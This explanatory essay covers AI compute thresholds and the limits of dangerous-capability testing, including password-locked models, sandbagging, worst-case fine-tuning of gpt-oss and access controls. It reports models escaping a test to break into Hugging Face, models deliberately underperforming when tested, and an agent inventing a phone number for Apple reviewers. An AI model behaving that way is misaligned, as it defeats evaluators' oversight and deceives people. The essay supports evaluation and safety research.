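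If the threshold is set too high, the rules can miss serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, after which OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

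At a sixfold yearly gain, that reduction would offset about 15 months of progress. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more small developers whose models are far from the frontier. SB 53 partly provides for such updates by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

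## What dangerous capability tests can and cannot show

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but someone still has to find out what those models can do. Developers and government institutes run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview's hacking skill this way. Success in such a test is good evidence of an ability, but failure is much harder to interpret, and developers usually cite failures when they argue that a model is safe to release.

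### From a threat to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. For cybersecurity, a test goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the threat. OpenAI defines a "High" level of ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
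2. Choose tasks to stand in for the threat. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they use capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks.
3. Prepare the model. Testers write prompts and provide tools, usually through a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best scaffold available. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model, because users could do the same.
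4. Let the model attempt each task, often several times, and score the results.
5. Compare the score with a threshold chosen beforehand. An internal advisory group then decides whether the model has reached the High level, or asks for a closer study, for example by outside experts.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. Each step leading to that decision involves a judgement that could be wrong. A model might fail every capture-the-flag challenge and still help criminals in a way the challenges don't test.

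Testers also look only for threats that somebody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most developers scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. The grades measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what they do. But the lack of commitments to look for unknown risks is serious, because few people would have thought to test an image decoder for the ability to add.

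### What a failure shows

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and has the same probability p of succeeding each time. The chance that every attempt fails is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Testers who see no success in 100 attempts can therefore be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 3%. They can't conclude that it is zero:

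| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 tries | Chance of at least one success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 23% |

If a system succeeds on 1% of tries, testers who stop after 100 tries will miss the ability more than a third of the time, while a user who makes 256 tries will very probably succeed. To show that the success rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

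A low success rate matters less when an attacker can fail repeatedly without being noticed. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can run a model thousands of times on a private computer, while someone breaking into a company's live network may set off an alarm on the third attempt.

The calculation also applies only to one combination of model, prompt, tools and limit on time or tokens, because the probability p may change if any of these does. For example, the phrase that made GPT-3 reason step by step more than quadrupled its score on one set of problems. A hundred failures without the phrase would not have shown how often the model would fail with it.

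Many published tests leave out information that readers need to judge whether a better set-up would change the results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text could be checked, only 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and the gap has been growing. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The study did not rerun the tests, so it can't show how many of the conclusions would change with a better model or set-up.

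Small handicaps in testing can compound. If a tester makes nine choices and each one preserves 90% of a model's performance, the model will show 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what it could do. Real handicaps are not independent, since a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt, but a tester could still badly underestimate a model without making any glaring mistake.

### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much people can improve a model after its developer has finished the main training. Different tests use different scales, so they converted each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

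C′ / C.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat the original GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Other methods gave similar results:

| Improvement | Gain on the tests used | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
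|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| A scaffold that gives sub-tasks to copies of the model | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

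Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single one. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with French, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. Developers have since built many of these methods into their products, so the methods would add less to a current model.

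Few organisations can still afford to train a leading model, but many can afford to build a scaffold or do a small amount of fine-tuning. A developer that tests a model before release cannot include methods that users will invent a year later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means that a developer should introduce protective measures while a model still tests below the level the developer considers dangerous.

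### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Testers normally can't check whether they have found everything a model can do, because nobody has a full list of its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models and deliberately hiding some of their abilities.

They fine-tuned a model on two kinds of example. If the prompt contained a password, the example showed a strong model's answer. If it didn't, the example showed the answer of a much weaker model. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write poor code, like that of a model with 1 billion, unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. The results depended mainly on what the tester had to work with:

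| What the tester had | What happened |
|---|---|
| A few correct solutions to programming or maths problems | Most of the hidden ability returned, often after a single example |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it returned |
| Many solutions from a weaker model, often wrong | The model did better than its teacher, but often far below its hidden level |
| Correct solutions only from a subject the researchers had not locked | Little returned in the locked subjects |
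| No solutions, but a way to mark the model's own attempts | Most returned for programming, but little for maths when the model almost never got a problem right |

One example cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights, which is a much clearer result than most fine-tuning experiments give. Fine-tuning also restored abilities in subjects the examples didn't cover. When the researchers locked several subjects, even with different passwords, training on correct answers in one often unlocked the others.

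The failure in maths happened because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model produces during training. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best. A model that is able to solve a problem but succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts will almost never produce a success in a round of 640.

These failures matter most for the strongest models. Testers can only write good examples of tasks that people or other models can already do. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of every available teacher, testers have to rely on marking its attempts, which works only if it sometimes succeeds and they can recognise success. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Their own results with weak teachers suggest that such a test could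 miss much of what a model can do.

The locks were probably easy to break because the researchers added them at the end of training. Small models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock. A real model might also fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal processing, and not only its answers, when the password is missing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises their results. Prompting was enough to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that this model couldn't program.

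Another difficulty is finding something to compare a password-locked model with. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knew the password would not need to elicit the ability. In its experiments, writing the beginning of the model's answer for it partly recovered the ability, and the result served as a guide to the parts of the network that suppressed it.

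### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Developers of such models had usually tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, but users can remove refusals by fine-tuning. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

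The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero, which did not reduce its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could search the web, and in hacking, where it practised on 264 challenges.

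The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline. The fine-tuned model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task. In OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one biology measure and did worse on the others.

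The extra training in hacking barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model never completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Fine-tuning the model on another model's successful solutions, or having it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries might be practical for someone searching code in private but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden.

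The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. This is much better evidence of a limit than an ordinary failed test, because the testers had OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and several different approaches gave similar results.

The result still doesn't set a lasting upper bound on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they didn't try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a good approach too soon. Someone who knows nothing about hacking might fix these with a better scaffold. Although the weights are the same as in August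 2025, the methods available to people who downloaded them have changed.

They also judged the release partly by comparing the model with other open models, some of which already scored nearly as well in biology. They acknowledge that successive releases could each look like a small step and together reach a dangerous level.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If later training only uncovered abilities that a model already had, developers could set a firmer upper bound on its capabilities. They could test the model after training it to predict text, give it a very large number of tries at each problem, and treat the problems it solved as the limit of what reinforcement learning could bring out.

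Yue and colleagues defend a version of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one try, but with many tries the original models solved more of the problems. The solutions that the trained models wrote were also ones that the original models could already produce. An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

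| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with one try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues often found this kind of narrowing, and six popular training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, they found that distillation from a stronger model could give a model new ways of reasoning.

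*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can enable a model to do things it could not do before. Greenblatt and colleagues' maths training stalled because the model almost never found a solution to reward. A curriculum might plausibly avoid this, because a model that practises on easier problems first may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and the training can then build on those successes.

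The dispute is partly about what counts as already having an ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a sense the original model can produce any solution. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof in about one attempt in five. Nobody testing the original model would have found the proof, even though we could say that the training uncovered it.

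The experiments by Yue and colleagues are good evidence about the training methods and modest numbers of tries they studied, but they don't establish a ceiling for the much longer training that developers use now. The dispute over whether training created a skill or uncovered it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a finished model, because the danger is the same either way. It matters to a developer who wants to know before training what the next model will be able to do, and tests of the original model can't currently show that.

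### A lower bound and the need for a ceiling

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, because people keep improving their prompts and scaffolds. The blog AI Lab Watch replied, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities." Both are right, because the tests directly show only a minimum, but a company that releases a model without strong safeguards needs to know that the model can't do certain things.

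Developers usually test a model on something easier than the real threat. If a model with every kind of help can't solve beginners' exercises, it is very unlikely to take over a defended network. This argument is reasonable while a model is far below the dangerous level, provided the exercises test skills the attack needs. It was once enough for most purposes. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Models can now complete simulated attacks from beginning to end, so the argument no longer works for many kinds of hacking.

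Mahran, who works at the software company Incorta, argues that a more basic problem would remain even if elicitation were perfect. His theory describes models and testers by which differences they can detect. Imagine a tester who shows cards in four shades and asks for their colours. The tester can tell red from blue, but can't tell light from dark:

| What the model can tell apart | What it can do | What the tester can conclude |
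|---|---|---|
| Red from blue | Name every colour correctly | It can tell red from blue |
| Red from blue, and light from dark | Give exactly the same answers | It can tell red from blue |
| Only light from dark | Give one answer to light red and light blue, so one must be wrong | It failed to tell red from blue |

Suppose a test asks a model to tell red cards from blue ones, and the cards come in four shades. A model that can't tell red from blue will fail if the tester tries enough cards, so a pass shows that the model can make at least that distinction. A pass doesn't show whether the model can also distinguish all four shades, because a model that can may ignore the extra difference and give answers with no sign that it noticed.

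Failing a test doesn't establish the limit of a model's ability either, because a model that can draw a distinction may answer as if it couldn't. Mahran proves that a model able to draw every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's reply to every question, so nobody could tell the two apart from their replies alone. He concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model succeeds whenever it can. This assumption needs support, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and researchers have shown that models can underperform on purpose.

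The proof also assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, so the model can't remember earlier questions, and that the imitation is exact. The model would have to match every answer the weaker model would give, including its mistakes, and the proof doesn't show that any real model could work out what those answers are. It shows only that a suitable pattern of replies exists, much as the proofs about transformers show that suitable weights exist. The theory also covers only which differences a model can detect. Detecting differences is necessary for a skill but not enough, since a program that copies its input can detect every difference and do nothing useful.

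The central result is close to a truism, since identical replies give identical evidence. It is useful mainly because it identifies the assumption that tests can't supply. It is consistent with the experiments on locked models, because the proof covers only a fixed model and fine-tuning produces a different one by changing the weights. Researchers have also exposed deliberate underperformance by adding random noise to a model's weights, which sometimes raised its score. If the imitation is imperfect, a more discerning tester may be enough, or a record that the model can't alter, such as a log of the commands it ran.

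### Margins, repeated tests and realistic tasks

Developers can allow for what their tests miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, calls for safety margins. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level only because it could not rule this out. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so a model's failure on a dangerous capability test is no longer enough to permit its release. As a result, some harmless models get restrictions they don't need, and a company that faces competition may be tempted to shrink the margin. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice a smaller margin.

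The size of a margin also depends on how fast models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest measurements from METR, which measures time horizons at 50% reliability instead of AISI's 80%. By that measure, the best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose best model has a horizon one third of some worrying task length has less than six months before a new model reaches that length.

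Repeated testing helps with this, and OpenAI plans to test a model again after any major change, such as letting users fine-tune it. But good tests are becoming harder to make. METR needs people to do its tasks to find out how much time they take, and a 27-hour task fills more than three working days. Models already match or beat the skilled people METR tested on most of its coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks are a poor measure of how much more the models can do.

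Tasks that need judgement are even harder to test, because no program can mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are real weaknesses, but a small number of failures doesn't rule out occasional success. If experts read 20 designs and rejected them all, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14%. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on such tasks.

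Another response is to give a model one long, realistic job and study closely what it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. Ordinary benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because developers can train models on very similar tasks. They can also understate it, because a model may fail at an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a login puzzle or a broken button. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove the obstacle and let the model continue.

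Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It had to sign the app, write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the reviewers. This was visible in the logs, but a test that only checked whether the app appeared would have missed it. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, because agents might soon submit large numbers of spam apps.

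One success is enough to show that something is possible, so open-world evaluations are well suited to early warnings. They are poorly suited to comparing models or measuring reliability, because each job runs only once or a few times and outside help makes the model's own contribution harder to judge. They find the best result anyone has obtained so far, which is only a lower bound on what agents can achieve because someone with a better set-up could exceed it, although Kapoor and colleagues describe their aim as finding the upper bound.

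### Limiting access instead of ability

A developer that can't show what a model is unable to do may still be able to limit what the model can reach and who can use it. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards of this kind, such as giving a powerful model only to people the company has reason to trust, watching for misuse and stopping it early, or running the model in a system where it can't take harmful actions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for security work.

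Limits on access are easier to check than limits on ability. A model without a network connection can't attack a distant server, however skilled it is. But the developer has to find every route to the outside and update the list as it adds tools. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test that was supposed to contain them. Attackers can also get hold of trusted users' passwords or steal the model's weights.

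Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses them or what tools they are connected to. OpenAI therefore had to base its decision about releasing gpt-oss on an estimate of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and it could not undo the release if that estimate was wrong.
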